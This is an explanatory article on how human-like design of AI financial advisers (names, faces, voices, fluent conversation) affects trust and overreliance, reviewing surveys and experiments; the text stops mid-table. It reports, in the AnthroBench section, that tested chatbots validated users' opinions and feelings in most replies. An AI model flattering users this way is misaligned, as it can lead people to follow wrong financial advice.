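# Human-like design and overtrust in AI financial advice

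## AI financial advisers, human-like design and the meaning of overtrust

An AI financial adviser is software that advises people on money questions such as how much to save, which debt to pay off first and what to invest in. Banks, investment firms and technology companies offer such software, and many give it human-like features. Bank of America named its assistant Erica, and other firms add a face, a voice or a friendly way of talking. These features may draw in people who would otherwise get no advice. They may also lead people to trust the software more than it deserves and to follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists, computer scientists and finance researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments, with mixed results.

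### Two kinds of adviser

A robo-adviser gives or carries out investment advice without a human adviser, usually based on a questionnaire and fixed rules. Betterment and Wealthfront brought the idea to the American public around 2010. New customers answer a few questions about their age, their income, what the money is for, when they will need it, and what they would do if their investments lost a fifth of their value. Each answer carries points, and the total places the customer in a risk band. Each band has a ready-made portfolio, say 60% shares and 40% bonds, which the firm usually builds from index funds (cheap funds that hold everything in a market index). Many firms design these portfolios with a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The method finds the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk.

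Once the customer has paid in, the software buys the funds and keeps the proportions steady. If a good year for shares pushes them from 60% to 66% of the portfolio, the software sells some shares and buys bonds. Customers who give the same answers get the same portfolio. There are only a handful of portfolios, so the firm's staff can examine every possible recommendation before any customer sees one. But a customer whose problem does not fit the form gets no help with it.

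An LLM adviser runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, a fragment at a time. The user types a question in ordinary words. The provider's system combines it with the earlier conversation, the provider's standing instructions and any data it can look up, and the model generates an answer from all of these. The user can then object, add a fact or change the subject. The advice doesn't come from a fixed list of recommendations, so rewording a question may change the answer, and nobody at the firm reads the advice before the user does.

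Since the spring of 2026, some of these systems have also drawn on users' bank records. OpenAI announced this feature for American subscribers in May, in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and the model can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot move money. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, and in November Anthropic followed with a read-only test version for its paying American users (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). In *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Anthropic promises "straight answers from the accounts you connect".

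OpenAI's launch page shows two sample answers to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, the model suggested choosing a target, cancelling some subscriptions and moving money into savings on payday, advice that would suit almost anybody. With linked accounts, it listed the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May by category and proposed monthly caps of $450 on dining, $300 on shopping and $400 on transport, with a weekly grocery budget of $125 to $150. It estimated the total saving at about $705 a month and recommended an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings.

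The figures in the second answer are inconsistent. Dining had cost about $1,620 over those 98 days, or roughly $500 a month, so a $450 cap saves about $50, not the $200 in the plan. Shopping had cost about $390 a month and transport about $450, so their caps save about $90 and $50, not the $200 and $150 in the plan. Even if the user keeps to the lowest grocery budget and saves the full $30 listed for subscriptions, the total is less than $350 a month, half the plan's figure, unless the user's spending had risen steeply in the last few weeks. Someone who set up the $500 transfer would be about $150 short each month. The plan is fluent and every rule in it is sensible, and readers will notice the mistake only if they divide the totals by the number of months.

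### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice depend heavily on whom a survey counts. In the spring of 2026, the polling company Gallup asked American and Canadian adults where they had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of Americans had looked somewhere, and 18% of those had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. That is about 13 or 14% of all American adults, lower than the figure in Fortune's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026). About one in four members of Gen Z and millennials had used AI for this purpose, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Morga (2026) reports in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* that robo-advisers came well down the same list, below friends and below authors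 and influencers.

The habit is much more common among young investors. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were thinking of buying investments. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. OpenAI gives the largest figure, counting more than 200 million people a month who ask ChatGPT about money, for household budgeting as well as investing.

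### Design and impression

Human-like design means the cues a firm deliberately puts into a system to make it resemble a person. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) list names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and the use of "I". They distinguish these cues from anthropomorphism, in which the user reads human qualities into the system. In experiments, researchers use a questionnaire to measure the corresponding quantity, perceived human-likeness, which is how human the system seems to a given user.

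A cartoon face may not make a chatbot seem like a person to users, while a plain text box with no name can seem like one if its replies are apt enough. People have read understanding into such replies since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA turned its users' statements into questions. OpenAI's savings plan has no face or voice, but it is full of phrases such as "the plan I'd use".

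If researchers randomly assign users to an adviser with a name and face or to one without, any difference in trust between the groups comes from the design. If they only ask people how human the adviser seemed and how much they trusted it, a correlation between the answers doesn't show which influenced the other, because people who already like an adviser may describe it as more human for that reason.

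### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the adviser is able and well-meaning. Psychologists often divide it into cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence, and affective trust, which rests on warmth and felt care. A person can have cognitive trust in a calculator without any affective trust. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that trust guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort or to explore what it can do. A tired user may accept a savings plan she half doubts, and a user who trusts the plan may not follow it because he has no money left to save.

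Surveys mostly measure either trust or reliance. In Gallup's poll, no more than three in ten American adults had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and 3% had a great deal. Kemp and the news coverage compare this with the 18% who use AI and present the two as a gap between trust and use. The percentages do not show such a gap, because more people have some confidence in AI than use it, and every user could be among them. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance. It found that 41% of Canadians who use AI use it for financial advice, and 73% act on what they get. A survey of this kind cannot show whether they were right to act.

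Overtrust is trust higher than the adviser's actual reliability warrants, so it cannot be identified from a trust score alone. A user who expects an adviser to be right 90% of the time trusts it slightly too little if it is right 95% of the time. Another user, who expects an adviser to be right 70% of the time, has less trust than the first but is overtrusting if the true figure is 50%.

For real systems, reliability, the second half of the comparison, is hard to determine. OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals help evaluate its finance feature, and the default model at launch scored 79 out of 100 on the company's internal benchmark. Because that score combines accuracy with graded response quality, it is not the percentage of answers that are correct, and a user could not tell from it how much to believe the next answer. Reliability also varies with the question. The same model may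 explain an index fund correctly and then get a calculation wrong, as in the savings plan.

The FCA's survey suggests that some young investors' trust in AI rests on a mistake. Of those surveyed, 56% said they trusted AI tools, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. About a third expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, which users of general chatbots would not get. Most were aware of the risk of errors, as 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% agreed that its sources need checking. Yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone, so at least 24% held that view while agreeing that the sources need checking. Some of them may see no conflict because they think checking the links in an answer is enough. Their money depends on user oversight, which means whether they question the advice before acting on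 it, verify it and reject it when it fails.

### Why people might defer to a machine

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to machines that they know to be machines, a thesis known as "computers are social actors". In one of the best-known experiments, people took a tutoring session on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften their criticism of someone who is in the room. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon later explained that social cues trigger habits people have learned from dealing with one another, and that this happens without any belief that the machine has feelings.

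If that is right, telling users that their adviser is a machine will not stop the response, because they already know it. Freire and colleagues think something similar may hold for language models, whose fluent sentences can give the impression of a mind even to people who know better. However, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that the effect had gone. She suggested that people respond socially to machines that are still new to them. If so, chatbots might produce the effect now but lose it as people get used to them, or they might keep producing it because they talk.

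It is also easy to read too much into the thesis, which concerns social rules in general. People do not have a rule to believe everyone, and they are wary of salesmen and anyone who seems too friendly about their savings. A human-like adviser could therefore prompt suspicion as readily as trust, depending on what sort of person it resembles.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s in simulated cockpits, where people using a mostly reliable automated aid followed wrong prompts that their instruments contradicted and missed problems that the aid failed to flag. Both mistakes can also occur in household finance. A saver can buy a fund on an adviser's word although the fund's own documents state the fee, or overlook a wrong charge on a bank statement because the app that monitors unusual charges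 raised no alert.

People in those experiments deferred to something that looked like an instrument. Human-like design could reduce that deference if a chatty adviser called Emma seems more fallible than a table of figures. It could equally add social deference to the deference people already show. Ibrahim and colleagues expect it to add deference, because they think fluent and persuasive language worsens both automation bias and anthropomorphism. Users can also trust an algorithm too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A friendlier adviser might help such users.

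### Measuring whether people follow advice, and whether they should

The commonest measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user expects her investments to return 4% a year, the adviser forecasts 8%, and she revises her estimate to 7%. Her weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way towards the adviser's forecast. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if she overshoots it, and is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate.

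A mean weight of advice of 0.75 may describe a group in which everyone moved three-quarters of the way to the adviser's figure, or one in which three-quarters of people copied the adviser and the rest ignored the advice. A larger limitation is that the formula doesn't account for whether the advice was right. The user's move to 7% has a weight of advice of 0.75 whatever the investments go on to return. If they return 8%, the move cut her error from four percentage points to one, but if they return 5%, it doubled her error from one point to two.

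Researchers who want to know whether people rely on the right advice have to give them some that is wrong. They need a task whose correct answer they know in advance, such as a choice between index funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees. Three quantities then become measurable:

- Overreliance is following advice that is wrong.
- Underreliance is rejecting advice that is correct.
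- Advice discrimination is the share of users who follow correct advice minus the share who follow wrong advice.

Discrimination of 100 points would mean that everyone follows the good advice and no one follows the bad. At zero, users follow both equally often, so whether they accept advice is unrelated to its quality.

In a hypothetical study, two versions of an adviser give the same recommendations, some correct and some wrong. One version uses plain text, and the other has a name, a face and a warm manner. Users then rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

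| | Plain design | Human-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Follow correct advice | 80% | 85% |
| Follow wrong advice | 30% | 65% |
| Advice discrimination | 50 points | 20 points |

A study that used only the questionnaire would find no difference between the designs. A study in which all the advice was correct would find only a small one, 80% versus 85%. The harm appears in the third row, where overreliance has more than doubled.

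How much overtrust matters depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a decision turns out well whenever the user follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Users of the plain design follow 80% of correct advice and reject 70% of wrong advice, while users of the human-like design follow 85% and reject 35%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, users of the plain design decide well in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76% of cases, and users of the human-like design in 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35% = 65%. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the figures are 79% and 80%. The two designs do equally well at 87.5%. As models improve, a defender of friendly design can argue that getting users to follow more good advice is worth having them catch fewer errors. But this calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and one bad decision about a pension can lose more money than many good decisions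 about groceries save.

Advice discrimination can mislead on its own. If a design raised the rates at which people follow correct and wrong advice by 15 points each, to 95% and 45%, discrimination would stay at 50 points, but the number of people following wrong advice would rise by half. Studies therefore need to report both rates as well as the difference. Many experiments on human-like advisers measure only trust or the intention to use the adviser, which can change even when users are no better or worse at catching mistakes. The evidence needs to show whether human-like design reduces advice discrimination or only changes how people feel about the adviser.

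## How names, faces, voices and conversation make software seem human

The cues that make an adviser seem human fall into four groups: identity, appearance, voice and conversational behaviour. Identity means a person's name, such as Erica or Claude but not ChatGPT, and usually the gender that comes with it. Appearance ranges from a simple icon to a photograph to a moving face that looks at the user. Voice means speech, which is now nearly always synthetic. Conversational behaviour includes the use of "I", small talk, sympathy and timing, such as the three dots that some chat windows show before a reply.

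Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, divide the cues differently, into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones. Cognitive cues are signs of thought, such as a system correcting itself or admitting that it is unsure. They grade every kind of cue from low to high intensity, so a face can range from two dots for eyes to an avatar modelled on a known individual. They also warn that a face can put users off if it is more human than the conversation behind it. This is a version of the "uncanny valley" that the roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970.

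### Erica and the UBS avatars

Bank of America launched Erica in 2018 and named it after the last five letters of "America". Customers can type or speak to it. According to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), the bank's data scientists trained Erica to answer millions of different questions from a library of more than 700 responses, and it gives guidance on nearly 50 investment topics. In August 2025, Erica had a human name but worked more like a robo-adviser than an LLM adviser, because the bank's staff could read every response in advance.

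Use of Erica is still growing. Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025. Most of these interactions must be very short. By August 2025, customers had spent 18.7 million hours conversing with Erica over 3 billion interactions, an average of about 22 seconds each. Some interactions are just alerts, such as one about a falling balance, so real conversations probably last longer, though still with little time for small talk.

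The bank has since added generative AI to EricaAssist, a related tool for its staff. Bacudo (2026), in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*, reports that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use the tool, which summarises why a customer is calling and suggests what to do next. Customers still speak to a human employee, but that employee may be following the software's suggestion.

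The Swiss bank UBS went much further with appearance. Its *Can banks be available for clients 24/7?* describes an experiment with two avatars that appeared on a screen in client meetings, spoke and made eye contact. One was a copy of Daniel Kalt, the bank's chief investment officer for Switzerland. The other, Fin, handled simple banking tasks such as changing a billing address. Finextra reported in 2018 that the developers had captured Kalt with more than 100 cameras and had given Fin a non-human look. UBS therefore kept the human face for investment matters. According to Fortune (2018), the bank copied Kalt because he was in very high demand and a copy could meet several clients at once.

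UBS planned that test to last three months, and it is unclear whether the bank kept using the Kalt avatar afterwards. For its newer avatars, the software company Synthesia records an analyst's likeness and voice, a language model turns the analyst's report into a script, and the avatar delivers the script on video, according to Finextra. Celent, a research firm, dates the first client videos to early 2025, and Identity Week puts the number of analysts with avatars at about three dozen. The videos have a real person's face and voice, but clients can't ask questions. UBS separately piloted a chatbot for its research in late 2025.

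### What users notice in a chatbot

Erica has a name and the UBS videos have faces, but neither product shows which cues users respond to. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked users directly in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent four to five minutes typing to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, in their own language about everyday matters such as food. The researchers told them they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics.

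Almost 68% nevertheless rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% rated it somewhat or completely machine-like. The researchers then asked users what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. They read a sample of the answers to develop a list of themes, then used a language model to label all 1,100 answers with those themes.

| What users mentioned | Share of users |
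|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% |
| Grasp of the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Response speed | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, soul, morality or warmth | under 0.5% for each |

These percentages show how often people mentioned a theme, whether it made the software seem more or less human. The 22.5% includes both users who thought the replies came too fast for a person and users who found the pace natural. The answers are also people's own explanations, and people often misjudge what influenced them.

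On the questionnaire's rating scale, 75% of users called the chatbot at least somewhat conscious, although hardly anyone had raised the idea unprompted. By "conscious", some may have meant only that it seemed alert to what they had written. Studies that measure perceived human-likeness with such scales can therefore record beliefs that users hadn't formed until somebody asked.

On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like), ratings averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. Frequent AI users gave about the same ratings as people who seldom used it, which is some evidence against the idea that the impression wears off with familiarity. About three-quarters of users said they would like a chatbot to be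 more human-like.

Everyone in this study used the same chatbot, so the study cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had talked differently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how a chatbot talked. Their 115 participants, most of them around 20 years old, each had a series of short conversations with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the others, they varied two kinds of empathy: inferring what the user felt and appearing to share the feeling.

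Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal added 1.3 points to its perceived human-likeness on a 7-point scale. Nearly all of that gain came between the minimal and medium settings. Each kind of empathy added between 0.3 and 0.5 of a point, while competence made no significant difference. An AI financial adviser with an ordinary polite manner may already have most of the effect of warmth.

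### Voice and the word "I"

A firm can add a voice to its software without changing a word of the advice. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) used this to isolate the effect of voice in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. They built an imitation of an LLM with prewritten answers to 20 questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. None was about investing, though one was about whether an educational administrator would earn enough. They randomly assigned 2,165 American adults to one of four versions. Half read the answers, and half read them while a synthetic female voice spoke them. In each half, some saw answers that began "Here's what I found" and others saw "Here's what the system found".

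The voice raised perceived human-likeness, but by less than a point on a scale from 5 to 25. Participants who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, although the answers were the same in every version. The voice had no effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere.

The word "I" did not affect perceived human-likeness. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, and the researchers could only guess why. They suggest that participants may have stopped reading the preamble that opened all 20 answers. If so, the result would apply only to an "I" repeated in the same opening, whereas an LLM adviser might write "the plan I'd use" in the middle of a recommendation.

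These results come from an early stage of the technology. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same two cues on 1,530 Americans from four generations. Speech again made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, and "I" again had no general effect. Gen Z participants found the system less human-like and less trustworthy than older participants did, but the voice affected both groups about equally.

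That pattern complicates Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new. The generation that grew up with talking devices was more sceptical overall but still responded to the voice. However, the paper is older than its date suggests, since it gives Gen Z's ages as 18 to 26, which fits 2023 better than 2026. Its participants may also overlap with those of the earlier experiment.

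In the 2024 experiment, the voice only read out finished text after the user clicked a button. Voice assistants can now be interrupted and vary their tone, and *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes synthetic voices that companies engineer to sound human. A voice that takes part in the conversation might have a larger effect, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

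### Faces and eye contact

Most evidence on faces comes from robots and shopping assistants, but there is one large experiment on financial advice. Kaiser, Schallner and Manewitsch (2023), in *Eye Contact Matters for Consumer Trust*, ran it at the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions with 4,500 Americans. They asked participants to imagine that they had a large sum to invest and randomly assigned them to one of nine advisers, about 500 people to each. Eight of the nine were four figures that each came in two versions, with and without eye contact:

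- a human adviser, played by an actress
- a filmed physical robot called Furhat
- a virtual robot with a human face
- a virtual robot with a plastic face

The ninth was a website that asked questions and gave advice in text. The researchers had recorded the speaking parts in advance and joined them into a dialogue, so an adviser who "made eye contact" could not react to where the participant was looking. Afterwards, participants chose how much to invest and whether a human or a machine should manage the money. Their pay depended on how the simulated investment performed.

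People trusted the human adviser most and preferred the robots to the website. Those who had met a robot were also more likely to let a machine manage the money than those who had used the website. But the robots had a face, a voice and spoken dialogue, which the website lacked, so the comparison cannot show how much each feature mattered.

The eye-contact comparison is cleaner because only the gaze changed. On 7-point scales, participants rated robots as follows:

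| | With eye contact | Without eye contact |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.46 | 5.31 |
| Trust | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| Liking | 5.51 | 5.29 |
| Satisfaction | 5.53 | 5.36 |
| Willingness to recommend | 4.94 | 4.75 |

All five ratings rose by between 0.13 and 0.22 of a point, with liking rising most and trust least. Differences this small can be statistically significant in a sample of thousands and still mean little to any one customer. The amount people invested did not differ significantly.

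Kaiser and colleagues advise firms to build eye contact into their AI advisers, and warn consumers that people tend to trust human-like AI more and follow its advice more. Their figures weakly support the claim about trust. The only difference they report in following advice is between the robots and the website, when participants were asked who should manage the money. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

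### Counting human-like behaviour over several turns

A firm chooses whether to give its AI adviser a name or a face, but it may not know how the adviser talks, because an LLM writes each reply afresh. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a tool that counts 14 human-like behaviours in four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

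| Category | Behaviours | Example in a conversation about money |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns | "My sister and I split our bills that way." |
| Expressions of inner states | Desires, emotions, agency | "I'm worried about that loan." |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory input | "I walked past that branch yesterday." |
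| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user | "Anyone would be anxious about a bill like that." |

The researchers wrote 120 opening messages by hand and had a model adapt each one to eight situations, such as planning a trip or coping with burnout, for a total of 960. Another language model plays the user and continues each conversation until both sides have sent five messages, which yields 4,800 replies from every model under test. A word count finds the first-person pronouns, and three further models judge whether each reply shows any of the other 13 behaviours. Each judge assesses a reply three times and takes its most frequent verdict. A behaviour counts as present if at least two judges find it.

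The researchers tested four 2024 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. All four showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Only first-person pronouns and validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings) appeared in more than half of each model's replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The study did not include conversations about financial advice, which could resemble trip planning when a user wants to compare two funds, or life coaching when a user is frightened about debt.

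For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, so this does not show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour occurred at random in 20% of replies, it would appear in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of five-reply conversations, but in the first reply of only 20%. It would therefore first appear after the opening reply in 70% of the conversations that contained it. Either way, a firm that checks only its AI adviser's first answers will miss most of the conversations in which a later reply expresses worry about a customer's loan.

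Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to give a human-like reply if its previous reply was human-like. The model may be keeping to a style it has started, or some topics may simply invite sympathy throughout a conversation.

To find out whether the counts match what people perceive, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Average perceived human-likeness was 4.0 out of 5 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. When people wrote about the chatbot afterwards, those who had used the first version described it more like a person.

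### Fluent conversation without a name or face

The effects in these experiments varied widely, though they are hard to compare because the researchers used different questionnaires and some altered their chatbots more drastically than others. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth changed perceived human-likeness by about a fifth of the scale. The behaviours that AnthroBench counts changed it by nearly as much, and the synthetic voice of 2024 changed it by less than a twentieth.

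Those figures don't capture the effect of fluent conversation, the largest part of the cue, because even the coldest chatbot in these studies replied fluently to whatever the user had just typed. The version of Gemini told to avoid human-like behaviour still scored above the midpoint of the scale. So did the chatbot that could not claim any human characteristics, and its users pointed to the flow of the conversation more than to anything else. None of these experiments removes fluency while keeping everything else the same, and it is hard to imagine how one could.

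Fluent language gives the impression of a mind, an effect that Freire and colleagues call "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that a machine might utter particular words when prompted but could never arrange words to suit every situation, and he took that ability as the sign of reason. Until recently people had no reason to doubt this, because only other people could talk with them about any subject. ELIZA's users could expose its limits within a few exchanges, whereas an LLM can keep up a varied conversation for as long as the user likes.

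However, in a second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which was mainly about trust, a human name and icon, informal language and irregular timing together raised perceived human-likeness about as much as a warm, sociable manner did. Names and icons may therefore still make a chatbot that already talks well seem more human.

A firm can make a robo-adviser seem less human more easily than it can an LLM adviser. Without its mascot and first name, a robo-adviser is a form that produces a portfolio, and it works as well as before. The provider of an LLM adviser can remove the name, face and voice, and can instruct the model not to sympathise or claim to have relatives. But the service itself is conversation, so the adviser will still answer a worried question about a pension in clear sentences that take account of what the user said two minutes earlier.

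## Does seeming human raise trust?

Firms that give their software a friendly manner generally expect customers to trust it more. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) provides some of the strongest support for that expectation. It reports four experiments with people who already invested their own money, each comparing an ordinary online form with a chat window that asked the same questions in the same order.

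### Conversation in place of a form

In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 307 investors to answer questions about their finances, goals and attitude to risk using a form, a plain chat window, or a chat window with emoticons and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!" The investors then rated their affective trust by saying how far they agreed with three statements, including that the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me". Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.27 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendlier chat. Users of both chats also thought the firm behind the adviser cared more about their welfare.

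The other three studies compared the form with the friendlier chat and looked at decisions as well as ratings.

| Study | Investors | Decision | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 309 | Share of play money invested | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 154 | Accepted a portfolio that contradicted their own answers | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| 4, without a notice | 259 in all | Share placed in funds with higher fees | 33.0% | 44.0% |
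| 4, with a notice | | Share placed in funds with higher fees | 32.5% | 39.7% |

In the second study, each person received 100,000 virtual coins and a portfolio that matched their answers. Coins they invested could gain or lose value, and coins they kept earned nothing. Most of the seven-point gap came from people who invested everything, which 19.4% of chat users and 7.8% of form users did. Among everyone else, the average share invested works out at about 54% for chat users and 52% for form users.

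Participants could also win real money but not lose it. One of them, drawn at random, received 1% of any profit, so a profit of 8,000 coins was worth $80. A player who had thought this through would have invested every coin with either adviser, so the chat users' larger investments suggest more confidence but don't count as a mistake.

The third study comes closer to measuring overreliance. The software recommended the opposite of what each investor's answers called for, so cautious people got a portfolio heavy in shares and adventurous people got one that mainly preserved capital. Chat users accepted these portfolios nearly twice as often as form users, and the gap was about the same for both kinds of investor. The researchers call the recommendations objectively wrong, which is a little strong for some of them. They divided investors at the midpoint of a risk score, and neither portfolio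 would have been a terrible choice for someone who scored close to it. The study also can't be used to calculate advice discrimination, because every recommendation was wrong and chat users might have accepted good portfolios more often too.

In the fourth study, the researchers led investors to believe the ideal portfolio held 30% in actively managed funds, which charge more because staff pick the investments. The adviser then recommended holding more than that to beat the market. Form users went only slightly above 30%, while chat users went well above it. Half the investors first saw a conflict-of-interest notice, which warned that an automated adviser might be programmed to serve the company providing it. Chat users who saw the notice put 4.2 percentage points less into the actively managed funds than those who did not, but that difference could be due to chance.

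It is less clear that these investors were responding to human-likeness. None of the four studies tested the effect of a name or a face, and only the first separated the effect of the chat window from that of emoticons and acknowledgements. Affective trust rose by 1.10 points in that study, with 0.63 coming from moving the questions into a plain chat window and 0.47 from adding the emoticons and acknowledgements. Hildebrand and Bergner conclude that people can come to trust a machine without any human-like traits through back-and-forth exchange.

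Taking turns could itself be a human-like trait, since GPT-4o users mentioned conversational flow most when explaining why it did or didn't seem human. But GPT-4o could answer whatever they typed, whereas this chat was a fixed questionnaire with a different layout. In a preliminary test, Hildebrand and Bergner checked that people noticed the turn-taking and the friendly touches, but they did not report whether the adviser seemed human.

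The two designs also differed in ways that have little to do with conversation. The chat took 288 seconds on average and the form 162, and people may be more inclined to go along with a result after spending longer on it. The wording of the trust questions matters too. One statement was that the adviser displays a warm attitude, and people who agreed may only have been describing its thanks and smiling faces. *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a review of 114 finance publications from 2018 to 2025, found that researchers across the field define and measure trust inconsistently. The four studies here measured only affective trust, so they can't show whether chat users thought the adviser was more competent.

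None of this explains the result of the third study, in which investors answered the same questions but made different decisions. Something about the chat made them more willing to accept a bad portfolio.

### A robo-adviser called Alex

Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky tested a much smaller cue, a first name. Dolan (2026) describes their experiment in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*. The 298 participants, all in a relationship, imagined that they had inherited $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. They then received advice to switch to the other fund and rated how likely they were to do so. One group received the advice from their romantic partner, another from an unnamed robo-adviser, and the third from a robo-adviser called Alex.

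People were about as willing to follow Alex as their own partner, but less willing to follow the unnamed adviser. In the researchers' statistical model, affective trust accounted for most of the difference. Hermann and Alberhasky tested the name in only one experiment. In three others, with 301, 445 and 376 people, participants again preferred their partner's advice to an unnamed AI's. They were just as willing to follow their partner's advice when the partner had used AI to prepare it.

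It would be surprising if a first name alone made people trust an adviser as much as someone they love, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. With roughly 100 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average), so it could have missed a moderate preference for the partner. The participants also read about an adviser instead of using one. A name is a large part of what a reader learns from a description of a few lines, but it may hardly matter after several minutes of conversation.

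Hermann and Alberhasky present the name as a remedy for AI aversion, people's reluctance to take advice from a machine. That reluctance may depend on who else could give the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a financial professional instead of a partner. In its three experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from one or the other, and their payment depended on the outcome. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose an adviser beforehand, most chose the professional. They seem to have underestimated the AI until they saw its recommendations.

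That experiment did not vary human-like design, and ChatGPT's recommendations may have been better or better written. It does suggest that an AI adviser doesn't need to seem human to win people over. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, draws on two other papers to argue that people trust AI with money partly because it seems to have no agenda and doesn't judge them. If so, a firm that makes its adviser seem like a caring acquaintance could lose some of that trust.

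### Name, photo and style in an investment chatbot

A larger experiment independently varied three features that a firm would normally combine: a chatbot's name, picture and writing style. This 2×2×2 design gave eight versions of the chatbot. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, nearly all American, ask the simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. A panel beside the chat suggested what to type, to keep the conversations similar, and the chatbot finished with a specific recommendation. The researchers then measured how human-like it seemed to participants, on a scale from 1 to 7.

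| Cue | Machine-like version | Human-like version | Machine-like average | Human-like average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
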